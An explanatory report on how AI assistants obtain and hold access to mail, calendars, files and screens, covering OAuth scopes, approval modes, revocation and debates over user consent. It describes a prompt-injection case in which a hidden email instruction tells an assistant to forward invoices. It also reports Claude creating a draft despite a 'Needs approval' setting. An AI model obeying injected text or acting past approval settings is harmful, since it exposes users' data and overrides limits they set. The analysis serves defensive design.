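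ChatGPT administrators enable read and write actions separately, according to OpenAI's guide to administrator settings, *Beheerdersinstellingen beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*. Google gives administrators one setting for Gemini's access to Workspace apps, which they can vary by department but not by action.

Most of these choices don't change the scope. Anthropic notes that Google's consent screen for Gmail mentions sending, although Claude by default asks before it sends anything. A user who connects Gmail only to search it therefore also gives Anthropic's software permission to send, and relies on that software not to use the permission. With a read-only token, Gmail would block sending even if the assistant's own controls failed.

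A connector can also gain abilities after the user has agreed to it. In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations*, Claude couldn't create or change emails or calendar events. By August 2026, 9to5Google had reported that Claude could send, reply to and forward mail.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. Microsoft has made changes to a connector's tools quicker and harder to track. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a 2026 Microsoft notice, explains that Copilot now fetches a connector's list of tools while it is running. Microsoft screens new tools automatically, but administrators see a placeholder instead of the old fixed list and cannot turn off the updates without disabling the whole connector.

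### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft's federated connectors use the Model Context Protocol, as do the custom connectors that users can add to Claude. The protocol's rules for authorization build on OAuth, and the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets out how an assistant's software obtains a token for a connector's server. With a calendar server, the process would go roughly like this:

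1. The assistant's software asks for next week's events without a token. The server refuses, names the scope that the request needs (say, `events:read`) and points to a description of where to get a token.
2. The software finds the server that issues tokens, identifies itself and opens the user's browser there. The user approves the request.
3. The software receives a token that is valid only for this calendar server. Other servers must reject it, so a dishonest connector cannot use a token it receives to get into a different service.
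4. Later, the assistant tries to add the dentist appointment. The server refuses again because the token covers only reading, and it names `events:write` as the missing scope.
5. The software asks the user for a new token that covers both scopes, then repeats the request.

The last two steps are called *step-up authorization*. They resemble a phone's runtime permissions, since the user decides whether to allow writing when the assistant first needs to write. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that OAuth deployments were often designed for short interactions, but an agent's task may run for a long time and need more access along the way.

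Step-up authorization is better at delaying excess access than at removing it. Each new request includes the scopes from earlier ones, so the assistant doesn't lose access it may need for other work. The procedure has no step for giving up `events:write` once the appointment is in the calendar.

If the server doesn't name a scope at the start, the assistant's software falls back on a less careful method and requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol, that list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

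The protocol makes authorization optional. Connectors that run as local programs on the user's computer get their credentials from their environment, such as a key in a settings file, with no consent screen. The token issuer designs the consent screen, and the server's developer decides how fine the scopes are. The protocol allows but does not require a server to work out the required scope from the details of a request, so a calendar server could offer access to July alone.

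The authorization rules also don't cover approval of individual tool calls. A token with `events:write` lets the assistant create the right appointment, the wrong one, or an entry that copies the treatment plan into a shared calendar. Whether the user sees the entry before it is created depends on the assistant.

### Approvals during a task

Wu and colleagues observe that products such as ChatGPT have adapted their permission models from older systems. They think asking for permission once, at the start, may still suit OAuth connections. Asking at the moment of use worked on phones because an app needs only a few resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one request. Asking about each one would keep interrupting the person whose work the agent was meant to take over.

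Products therefore let users give one answer that covers more than one action. When ChatGPT is about to add the dentist appointment, it may show a card with the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four possible answers, "Deny", "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow", though not every card has all of them. In the settings, users can also have ChatGPT ask every time, or only before it makes changes. If they choose nothing and no other policy applies, ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, editing a record, making a purchase and sharing health information may need more review.

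Assistants differ in what each permission covers. Claude's connectors have a setting for each tool. When Claude works in a browser, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes approvals for a single action or for a whole website. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists three choices for letting Gemini operate apps on an Android phone: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer jobs, asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing the web.

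Choosing "Always allow" approves future actions as well as the current one. The user has to decide about all later calendar entries based on one harmless entry, and a later one could be an invitation that gives a stranger the user's home address.

Similarly worded approval options can also grant very different amounts of access. For a Claude connector, "Always allow" might cover only the tool that creates events. In ChatGPT, it covers supported future actions in the connected account, except those that need extra safety review. In Claude in Chrome, it covers a website, so a user who chooses it on a webmail site lets Claude act on every message there.

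OpenAI doesn't offer the option to employees in managed workspaces, and Claude in Chrome still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

Users can later change an app's permission in ChatGPT, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't revoke the account access granted at the provider. To stop future access, users have to disconnect the account. Even then, data the assistant has already retrieved may remain in old chats.

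Some products let users hand over all approvals. Claude in Chrome has three modes: "Manual", in which Claude asks the user; "Auto", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it flags as unsafe; and "Skip", in which Claude acts without asking the user or running the check. Auto is the default in the newer version of the side panel. Since people approve most prompts, an automated check may well stop more harmful actions than a tired user would. But it blocks only actions it flags as unsafe, and a user may object to a safe one, such as opening the letter about the treatment plan.

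Scheduled tasks also weaken approvals. Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that users who are offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Some tasks will wait for confirmation, but Google still advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

### Limits by data, action, time and purpose

The designs differ most in how they limit data and actions. The table shows the main limits available in each.

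| Design | Data | Actions | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail scopes | Headers or whole messages, from all senders and dates | Separate scopes for reading and sending | Until revoked, except for add-ons | None |
| ChatGPT apps | By connected account | Read, low-risk or all | Once or until changed | None |
| Claude connectors | By service and account | By tool | Once, for a conversation or until changed | None |
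| Claude in Chrome | By website | Some always need approval | Once or until changed | Approved plan, in the older side panel |
| Gemini | One connection for all Workspace data | Confirmation before some actions | Until disconnected | Relevant sites only, when browsing |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot's federated connectors | By service and group of employees | Reading only | Until disabled | None |

Limiting what an assistant can use data for is the hardest control to build. Gmail's server cannot detect whether a request for a message is part of the search for a dentist or something else. The older side panel in Claude in Chrome comes closest to limiting purpose. Claude proposes a plan listing the websites and steps it intends to use, the user can approve or change the plan, and Claude has to ask before departing from it. The newer panel has no such plan.

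Time limits are easier to build, but few of these products have them. Strawberry, a smaller AI browser, has permissions that apply to a single chat and expire when it ends. A user could let the assistant edit the calendar for the dentist task without having to remember to withdraw the permission afterwards.

In a few cases, someone other than the user limits what the assistant can access. According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, Gemini cannot open a shared Drive file if its owner has blocked downloading, copying and printing. It also cannot read an inbox that a colleague has delegated to the user. These rules protect people who never had a chance to approve the assistant, although a file's owner has to stop human readers from downloading the file in order to block Gemini.

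### What code enforces and what depends on the model

Some limits hold whatever text the model produces. Gmail's server rejects requests outside the token's scopes, and the assistant's software does not run tools that an administrator has blocked. An approval card is also such a limit if the software holds back the action until the user approves it.

Other limits depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic states that Claude reads connected data only when a request requires it and "retrieves the minimum information needed". But if the access token covers all 20,000 messages in a Gmail account, the model chooses which ones to search for and open, and Gmail will supply any of them. Google writes that Gemini Spark is "designed to ask" before it sends messages or makes purchases, but that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. Google doesn't say whether fixed code or the model decides when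 to ask.

Anthropic's list of things Claude in Chrome may never do mixes limits that code can enforce with limits that require judgement. Ordinary code could block certain downloads, for example. The list also forbids "completing instructions from emails or web content", but no simple rule can enforce that against prompt injection. In auto mode, code runs a check before every action, but the verdict is a judgement, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

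The difference matters most if one of the messages in the dentist search contains a hidden instruction to forward the month's invoices to a stranger. If the token is read-only, Gmail rejects the request to forward them, though the assistant might still leak their contents through another tool. If the token allows sending but the software requires approval, the user sees a card for a message they never asked for and can decline it. In Auto mode, the check might catch it. If the user has chosen "Always allow" for sending, almost the only safeguard left is the model's ability to recognise the trick.

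Leaving Gmail disconnected doesn't fully remove the risk either. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini can use websites, including those where the user is signed in, even if the related apps aren't connected. Gemini could open the same mailbox in a browser tab. Google says Gemini keeps to sites relevant to the task, but the mailbox is relevant to a dentist appointment.

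## Seeing what an assistant observes and withdrawing access

Someone who has disconnected Gmail from Gemini could easily miss Gemini opening the same mailbox in a browser tab. To find out, they would have to see it happen, look at a record afterwards or check a list of Gemini's permissions. Phones, computers and assistants offer all three in some form, with different gaps.

### Indicators, records and lists

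*Indicators* appear while software is observing something. iPhones and newer Android phones show a coloured dot when an app uses the camera or microphone, and video-call programs mark a window that the user is sharing. An indicator gives the user a chance to stop the observation. But it usually disappears when the observation ends, so a user who has looked away misses it, and it doesn't show what the software captured or where the data went. Most of what an assistant reads triggers no indicator. For example, a mail provider's server can send it 20,000 messages without any change on the user's screen.

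*Records* let the user check access afterwards. Android's Privacy Dashboard lists which apps recently used the location, camera, microphone and other permissions, and when. An assistant may also keep a history of the tools it called. For the dentist task, a good history would include the search, the four messages the assistant opened and the new calendar entry, whereas the phone's dashboard would at most show that the assistant had used the calendar. However, the assistant's maker decides what goes into the history, and neither record covers what happened to the messages once they reached the maker's servers.

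*Lists of standing grants*, such as Android's Permission Manager, the Mac's privacy settings and a mail provider's page of connected services, show what software has permission to access. They are the best place to find old grants that the user has forgotten. But each list covers only the permissions that its own system or provider manages, so a user may have to check the phone's settings, each account provider and the assistant itself to find everything one assistant can access.

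### Whether people know what they have granted

In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) studied how well 132 Android users knew the permissions on their own phones. For two weeks in 2022, the researchers' app checked the permissions of all other apps every two hours. It also asked participants whether particular apps currently had particular permissions. The average phone had 99 apps and about 300 granted permissions.

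When an app had a permission, participants knew this 49% of the time, wrongly believed it didn't 21% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know. When an app lacked a permission, only 34% of answers were correct, or 53% excluding "don't know" answers, which is hardly better than chance. The 21% is the most worrying figure for privacy, because in those cases participants thought they had kept an app out of something it could use.

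Few people looked at the lists often. Of the 132 participants, 108 had used the Permission Manager, 84 of them less than once a month. Only 20 had a version of Android with the Privacy Dashboard, and 11 of those had never heard of it. Prange and colleagues point out that people need a dashboard only occasionally, so low use isn't necessarily a failure.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about these tools and asked them to look at them. The number of permission changes in the second week didn't differ significantly from the number in the first. Not knowing about the tools was therefore probably not the main obstacle, at least in this group, where 125 people already knew they could revoke a permission.

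The app recorded 1,802 permission revocations, though Android may have made some of them automatically. Participants gave reasons for 682. The most common reason, given for 357, was that they didn't need the feature, while they cited privacy for 212. Someone who stops using an assistant for mail may never think to revoke its access to mail, because they still need the assistant every day for other things.

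The participants were mostly young Europeans who had volunteered for a study about permissions, so the general public may well know less. The study asked about ordinary apps and did not test whether people notice the camera and microphone dots. On access granted through accounts, Prange and colleagues cite earlier work on services connected to people's fitness data, which found that users rarely revoked access, either because they didn't know they had granted it or because they didn't know they could take it back.

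### Access that the Mac's settings don't show

On a Mac, even users who check the "Files & Folders" list in the settings can be misled about what an app can access. Oakley, a writer on macOS quoted in Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, explains that the settings leave out access given through the system's "open" window, even to a whole protected folder such as Documents. Choosing the folder lifts the restriction on it for that app. A separate part of macOS, the *sandbox*, handles this restriction, and the list doesn't reflect the change. The app can then have unrestricted access to the folder while the list shows it as blocked or omits it.

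If a user once pointed an assistant to the Documents folder to find a letter, and later turned off its access in the settings, the assistant could still read the folder. Tsai had assumed that this kind of access ended when the app quit. According to Oakley, it lasts until the user resets the app's privacy settings with an obscure Terminal command and restarts the Mac. A reader commented that even this hadn't worked, and that they had to start the Mac from another volume and delete a hidden attribute from the folder.

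Tsai more often has the opposite problem, in which macOS loses permissions and asks for them again. These reports don't show how many people either fault affects, but they do show that an app's absence from the list isn't proof that it has no access. In this case the user was careful from the start, choosing one folder for one purpose, but the resulting access was still neither visible nor easy to withdraw.

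### Microsoft Recall

Recall, a feature of Windows 11, takes pictures of the screen, called *snapshots*, every few seconds and stores them so that the user can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024. According to Neowin's *Microsoft shares more info about privacy controls in the new 'Recall' feature*, Microsoft promised at the time that the computer would process and encrypt snapshots without sending them to Microsoft, and that users could pause the feature, exclude apps and delete snapshots.

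Critics weren't reassured, and one called Recall "Microsoft-sanctioned spyware". Keeping the snapshots on the computer protects them from Microsoft, but a searchable history of someone's screen is also useful to a thief, a hacker or a controlling partner. Microsoft soon withdrew the feature.

BetaNews reported that Microsoft then changed Recall to be off unless the user turned it on, and added more encryption and a check through Windows Hello, which lets people sign in with their face or fingerprint. Windows Central's *Under pressure from privacy advocates, Microsoft agrees to filter passwords* describes another concession, a filter to keep passwords and credit card details out of the snapshots. The filter is on by default and runs on the user's device, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Users can also exclude websites, but only in browsers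 that Recall supports.

Recall was back by May 2025, but Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still describes it as a preview, available only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. In the autumn of 2026, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported that a more restrained alternative called Context Vault was in testing. A German news report, *Windows 11*, said in November 2026 that Microsoft apparently planned to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

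Making Recall opt-in was the most important improvement, because it no longer records the screens of people who never read the settings. Those who turn it on get an unusually clear view of what it has observed, since they can search the snapshots, and they can delete any they don't want. The filters are less dependable. A filter for passwords and card numbers might not catch a letter about dental treatment. A friend whose private message appears on the screen has none of these controls.

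### Apps that refuse to be observed

Signal, a messaging app, encrypts messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them. But messages must be readable on the screen, so an assistant that captures the screen gets the text without breaking the encryption. In May 2025, Signal responded to Recall by blocking screenshots of its own window by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, explains that Windows lets a program mark its window as protected, a feature meant to stop people from copying films. The protected area then appears blank in any screenshot, including Recall's.

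The method is crude because it blocks every program that takes screenshots. jlund acknowledges that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision may stop working properly. These users can turn the protection off after a warning and a confirmation, and they lose little by doing so unless they have turned Recall on. jlund blames Microsoft for the trade-off because it gave developers no way to exclude an app from Recall alone, even though Recall already left out private browser windows by default.

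In November 2026, Signal extended the approach to phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced measures against Siri AI and Gemini, which can both read the screen to answer questions or carry out tasks. On iOS 27, a setting called "Block Siri AI" prevents all screenshots in Signal. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) notes that users only have to update the app to get the protection.

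Signal's Android app blocks screenshots only after it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. It then notifies the user, who can turn the block off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains that Signal avoids a permanent block because, on many manufacturers' versions of Android, it can't detect when a screenshot has failed, and users wouldn't know why their screenshots didn't work. But Signal also can't detect assistants on every phone, and if the user turns the block off, the prompt doesn't return for 90 days.

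The Mac app has no such protection because Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots there. Whittaker also calls the phone measures incomplete, because an agent might read the app's data from files on the device. Signal can also protect only the device it runs on, so if one member of a group chat turns off the block or uses a Mac, an assistant on that device may be able to read everyone's messages.

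Accessibility functions are the hardest access route to block. Whittaker complains that third-party agents such as Meta's Muse use them as a "skeleton key" to other apps. Signal could try to hide its messages from these functions too, but screen readers need the same information to read messages aloud, so hiding it completely would shut blind users out of the app. A better solution has to come from the operating system, which could treat screen readers and AI agents differently, as Apple has started to do in the macOS 27.3 beta.

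Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for a simple, documented way for developers to block AI access to their apps' screens, files and notifications. The post also says that documentation is poor and that Signal spent months investigating how these assistants reach app data. It doesn't publish the results, so it is weak evidence about how much Signal content the assistants have stored.

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the servers for Siri AI, which Apple calls Private Cloud Compute, neither store the data they process nor make it accessible to Apple. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Whittaker's main objection that Signal used to be able to guarantee its users' privacy by itself, and now the guarantee also depends on Apple's design and word.

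### Excluding apps from Siri AI and Gemini

Users themselves can also stop the built-in assistant from reading an app. Apple added an "Excluded Apps" setting in iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, and macOS 27 has it too. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) explains that users choose which apps Siri, Search and suggestions may not read. Siri AI's list is separate from the one for Full Disk Access. Signal recommends the setting to Mac users, who have no screenshot block.

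Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the change. EFF had found Apple's earlier controls confusing and had campaigned for a setting that is easy to understand, even if users lost some features. Someone who excludes Signal, for example, can't ask Siri about a Signal message on the screen.

In Google's Gemini settings, users can stop the assistant from automatically reading text or taking screenshots, but only for all apps at once. A person who wants help with a web page but not with private messages has to turn the feature on and off, or use the separate "Ask about…" function, which these settings don't affect.

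Excluded Apps protects only people who know about it and think to use it, while Signal's block protects everyone who updates the app, including people who have never heard of Siri AI's screen reading. The default also matters to the people Signal users write to, who can't change the settings on someone else's phone.

### What withdrawal undoes

Revoking an account grant stops future access, though not always immediately. If a user revokes an assistant's access on Google's account page, the refresh token stops working. An access token the assistant already has may still work until it expires if the server checks only the token itself and not whether the user has revoked it. Disconnecting in the assistant's own settings is less certain to revoke the grant. The assistant's software should send the provider a request to cancel the token, but if it only deletes its own copy, the grant stays on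 the provider's list.

Revoking access doesn't reverse anything the assistant has done. A dentist appointment it added stays in the calendar, and a message it sent to the wrong person stays in that person's inbox. Copies of what the assistant read also remain, whether in old chats, its memory, a file of notes or the company's logs. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory drawn from it, and if only the memory is deleted, the assistant may be able to recreate it from the chat.

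Copies can also remain on the user's own device. In April 2026, EPIC's *CNET* (2026) quoted a warning that Signal messages could stay on an iPhone after the user had deleted the app. John Davisson of EPIC, a US privacy organisation, said that someone who deletes a secure messaging app reasonably expects its messages to be deleted too. An AI assistant did not cause this, but one with broad access to a device could find such leftover data in places the user would never think to check.

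When data is on a company's servers, the user depends on the company's retention rules, and deleting the data may not remove every copy. In 2025, if human reviewers had seen a Gemini chat, Google kept it separately from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. That same year, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased. The order applied for several months. A service that never stores the data, as Apple says of Private Cloud Compute, avoids this problem, although copies may still exist on the user's device.

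Training is the hardest use of data to undo. Deleting a conversation after a company has trained a model on it doesn't remove what the model learned. Companies can train a new model without the data but are unlikely to do so each time one person changes their mind. Opting out of training therefore helps most if the user does it before connecting a mailbox.

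## Arguments for and against relying on the user's consent

Opting out of training before connecting a mailbox is sensible, but it leaves all the work to the user, who has to know about training, find the setting and change it before connecting. Critics of consent doubt that people can do this work at all. They argue that users face too many decisions, that nobody knows beforehand what an agent will need, that a grant of access includes too little detail about how data may be passed on, and that many of the people affected are never asked. These arguments apply much less to some kinds of consent than to others.

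### Too many decisions

The best-known argument comes from Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, objects to laws that give people rights over their data and then let their consent legitimise nearly any use of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent gives people meaningful control only if they can weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data.
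2. Too many organisations collect and use data for anyone to do this with each of them.
3. Much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data over time, and no single decision reveals it.
4. Therefore, consent to one use at a time doesn't give people meaningful control.

Solove had the whole digital economy in mind, with its thousands of organisations. Someone with one AI assistant deals mainly with one company, so the number of organisations matters less, but the number of decisions still grows in another way.

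Suppose a user connects five sources (mail, calendar, files, messages and photos), each holding six kinds of data (health, money, work, family, travel and location), and gives the assistant ten kinds of task. Deciding which tasks may use which data from which source takes 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 decisions. At 20 seconds each, that is 100 minutes, which is tedious but possible. If the answer also depends on which of four kinds of recipient gets the data, the user has 1,200 decisions to make, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

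Asking for consent at the moment of use is worse because it takes so much of the user's time. As an illustration, a user who makes 20 requests a day, each needing four pieces of data, would answer 80 questions a day, or 29,200 a year. Even at ten seconds each, that would take about 81 hours. People have refused to do similar amounts of work before. Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, which would take a person about 201 hours a year, according to a 2008 estimate cited in *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024).

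Connectors reduce the number of decisions by bundling them. With one switch per source, the user makes five decisions instead of 300, but each yes answers 60 of the original questions. If a user connects their mail so that the assistant can find an appointment, the same switch also allows the assistant to use medical letters for shopping.

Solove illustrates the risk of bundling with a US law that once required a customer's consent for each film before a company could disclose that they had watched it. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed one consent to cover everything a person watched for two years. People deciding film by film will probably notice the one they want to keep private, but they may not think of it when giving blanket consent. "Always allow" has the same weakness. Yet asking frequently leads to fatigue, as with website cookie banners, which people accept mainly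 to make them go away.

The best reply is that nobody needs to make all 300 decisions. A person who never wants health data used for shopping can set one rule for all five sources. Solove accepts that people can manage their privacy selectively, but doubts that software can do the rest, because each decision requires weighing likely harms against benefits in particular circumstances. Solove also cites failed attempts at automation such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. But neither the US nor the EU legally enforced the signal, so its failure doesn't show that people can't state a general preference, and an assistant's own software could enforce one.

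This reply doesn't address combined data, though. A pharmacy receipt, a cancelled holiday and a dentist's letter may each be harmless to share, but together they can suggest an illness. Combining such information is much of what an assistant is for. A user could make each decision sensibly and still give the assistant enough data to infer things they would not have agreed to share.

### Needs that nobody knows beforehand

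The objection to constant interruptions is half of a wider argument that Wu and colleagues make about agents:

1. Existing systems ask for permission either at installation or when the software first needs the data.
2. Asking at installation works only if someone knows what the software will need, and an agent works this out during the task, partly from what its tools return.
3. Asking during the task works only if there are few questions, and an agent may have too many.
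4. Therefore, neither kind of permission suits agents.

In one example, a faulty or dishonest travel tool requests a passport number from the agent for a domestic flight, which doesn't require one. A user who agreed to "travel bookings" at installation could not have foreseen this. If the agent asked before sharing the number, the user could catch the problem, but only if they were still reading the agent's questions by then.

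*Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) makes a similar point about actions. Whether it is appropriate to delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use. Bagdasaryan argues that fixed rules and confirmations were good enough while software could do only a few things in a few settings.

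The argument about agents leaves out a third time to ask for consent, after the agent has received a request but before it starts work. *AC4A* describes a system that can infer the necessary permissions from the request or from the agent's plan. A language model turns the description into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. If the agent later needs a permission it doesn't have, the system shows which one is missing. The user then answers perhaps one or two questions per task instead of one per item. This helps less when the plan changes often, because each unexpected change leads to another question.

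Wu and colleagues call permissions indispensable. They propose software that learns from a user's past decisions and makes the next ones, and in their tests it was right about 85% of the time. But predicting that someone would consent isn't quite the same as getting their consent. Michael and Roesner observe that systems that learn from individual decisions can wrongly apply one answer to all later circumstances.

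Michael and Roesner also tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found much the same dilemma in practice. The products tended either to ask for approval often or to let a model decide, and gave users little to see or control. Claude once created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval", and a technical log marked approval as unnecessary. For the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was more transparent. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it on or off for a session.

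A hands-on test of five products shows how companies had handled the problem by then, but not whether they could do better. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner compared, twelve reduced the user's work, twelve enforced the rules without leaving the decision to a model, and five did both. Wu and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing against the two older kinds of permission, but it doesn't rule out every design that asks for the user's consent.

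### What "read mail" leaves out

Even when a user grants permission at the right moment, the permission may describe the wrong thing. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2007) presents the theory as a way to evaluate flows and to explain why only some of them cause public outcry. A patient can tell a dentist about a medical condition without losing privacy, but the dentist shouldn't tell the patient's employer.

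*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of an information flow that must all fit the norms: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient. The table applies them to the dentist's letter about a treatment plan and to a grant that lets an assistant read mail.

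| Feature | The dentist's letter | Limit in a "read mail" grant |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The patient | None |
| Sender | The dental practice | None |
| Recipient | The patient | The assistant, but not whoever it passes the information to |
| Type of information | Medical | Anything in the mailbox |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | None |

The argument against such grants follows from the gaps in the table:

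1. A flow is proper only if all five features fit the norms of its setting.
2. A "read mail" grant names one recipient and one store of data, and leaves the rest open.
3. Therefore, an assistant can stay within the grant and still pass information on improperly.

An assistant may have permission to read a user's mail and write to their calendar, with no rule about copying information from one to the other. It could then copy a treatment plan from an email into a calendar the user shares with colleagues.

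Stored memory makes it easier for an assistant to use information outside the context in which the user shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who shares medical information to get health advice and expects it to be used only for that, but the assistant later uses it in a professional context. A memory system that retrieves whatever is closest in meaning to the current request ignores where a fact came from and why the user shared it. Clearer consent screens wouldn't fix this. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum argues that even better notices have a basic flaw, because they assume people can understand what they would need to know to choose.

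This argument is difficult to apply because someone has to say what the norms are. According to *Say Something Else* (2026), people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. The norms for letters and medical records also developed around human readers, and there may not yet be a settled norm for an assistant that reads a friend's message to find a restaurant's address. Where no norm is settled, asking the user is a reasonable way to decide. Contextual integrity allows this, since "only with the person's consent" can itself be a transmission principle.

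A permission can also come closer to specifying which data goes to whom. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, a system that intercepts an agent's requests to outside services and tracks what private data they would disclose. It asks the user about each new disclosure and blocks any that the user hasn't permitted. For example, it might ask whether a dental practice may have the user's date of birth, which is much easier to judge than whether an assistant may access a mailbox. As a precaution, GAAP treats everything the agent gets from outside services as private. But it treats the user's own request as public, so the user must keep private details out of it.

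GAAP reuses earlier answers, so users should face fewer questions over time. But in the example above, adding the recipient to each decision raised the number of decisions from 300 to 1,200. Making grants fit their context better tends to require more decisions, and bundling decisions to save effort tends to make the grants fit less well.

### People who were never asked

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives a simple case. Alice and Bob use the same mail provider, and both agree to let it analyse their mail for marketing. Alice writes Bob a message full of details about Carol. The provider learns a lot about Carol, who has agreed to nothing. The same applies to an assistant that reads Bob's mailbox:

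1. A person can consent to the use of their own data, but not of other people's.
2. A mailbox contains what other people wrote, and facts about people who wrote nothing.
3. Therefore, the user's consent can't justify everything an assistant does with the mailbox.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) says that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their data.

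Asking all of them is hardly practical. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests that agents acting for several parties may need some form of group consent and negotiation. That could work for a shared project folder, but not for a mailbox with 20,000 messages. Asking Carol would also do harm, because it would reveal that Alice had been writing about her.

Defenders of relying on the user's consent can reply that users don't always need the sender's permission to let an assistant read a message. People have long shown letters to a spouse or let a secretary sort them, and few people think this requires the sender's permission. Senders rely on the recipient's discretion, which leaves the recipient some room to get help with the mail.

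This reply works well for the dentist's reminder, but less well if the assistant's maker keeps the messages, combines them with what other users' mailboxes contain about Carol, or trains a model on them. A secretary works for Bob and doesn't normally take the letters to the next employer. The argument therefore counts mainly against certain later uses of the mail, and a better consent screen for Bob doesn't address those uses, because Carol never sees it.

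### What consent does even when it works badly

The main argument for consent is that users want different things. Michael and Roesner imagine a single rule for all users that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would fail another who never wants an agent to send those details to anyone. If no rule suits everyone and only users know what they want, there is good reason to let them decide. Even Solove agrees that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and that respecting autonomy includes letting people make some poor choices.

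However, this argument only supports consent that expresses what the person wants. The traveller with strong views about their passport can use a setting to act on them. But the company learns very little about a person's wishes from a tap on the fortieth prompt of the day.

Another argument is that permissions can protect users who don't understand them. A missing permission can block a hidden instruction, as the read-only Gmail token did. In 2012, *User-Driven Access Control*, by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, argued against showing users a list of permissions at installation, partly because studies had found that people paid it little attention. But the paper kept the list as a way for an app to declare to the operating system the most access it will ever need, so that the system can enforce that limit if an attacker takes over the app.

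That protection comes from the system refusing access, and the user's agreement adds nothing to it. A user who approves every request gets hardly any of the benefit. The argument therefore supports narrow default permissions, which a company or operating system could impose without asking for the user's consent.

Consent also lets people change their minds, which Solove values even where the original consent was dubious. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when one agent has passed part of a job to another, the second may carry on after the user withdraws consent, as if it still applied.

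### Access that follows from an ordinary act

Roesner and colleagues thought that permission systems needed so many prompts because they couldn't detect what the user was doing inside an app. Their solution, *user-driven access control*, treats an ordinary action as permission. For example, pressing a camera button to take a picture gives the app access to the camera without a prompt.

For this to be safe, the press has to be genuine. The app therefore doesn't draw the button. It leaves a space for an *access control gadget*, a button that a trusted part of the system supplies, and three rules protect it:

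- The app can't change how the gadget looks.
- The gadget works only when it is completely visible and has been in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slip it under a finger that is about to press something else.
- The system accepts only input from a physical device, such as a mouse, touchscreen or microphone.

Access can last for one use, for a session or permanently. Choosing a file in the system's "open" window, as on a Mac, is an older example of the same idea. Two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, indicated that the approach matched users' expectations better than the systems of the time did. For example, people expected the clipboard's contents to stay private until they pasted them, but phones made the clipboard available to every app.

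This is a good solution to the problem of scale, because the user makes no extra decisions and grants access in a setting they understand. It works well when the user attaches a document or shares a window, but poorly for the dentist task, where the user only types the request and wants the assistant to find the message.

Roesner and colleagues allow a spoken command such as "Take a picture" to count as permission for the access it requires. That command identifies the device and the action exactly, but "find my dentist appointment" doesn't specify which messages to open. A model has to guess, so the permission no longer follows directly from what the user did.

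The rule about physical input has a similar drawback. An agent that pressed a gadget through accessibility functions wouldn't count as the user, so it couldn't grant itself access. But it also couldn't get past a gadget on its own while the user was asleep, and agents do much of their work in the background. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* reaches a compatible conclusion about phone apps, which is that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for data that apps use mostly while the user interacts with them, but background use needs its own authorisation.

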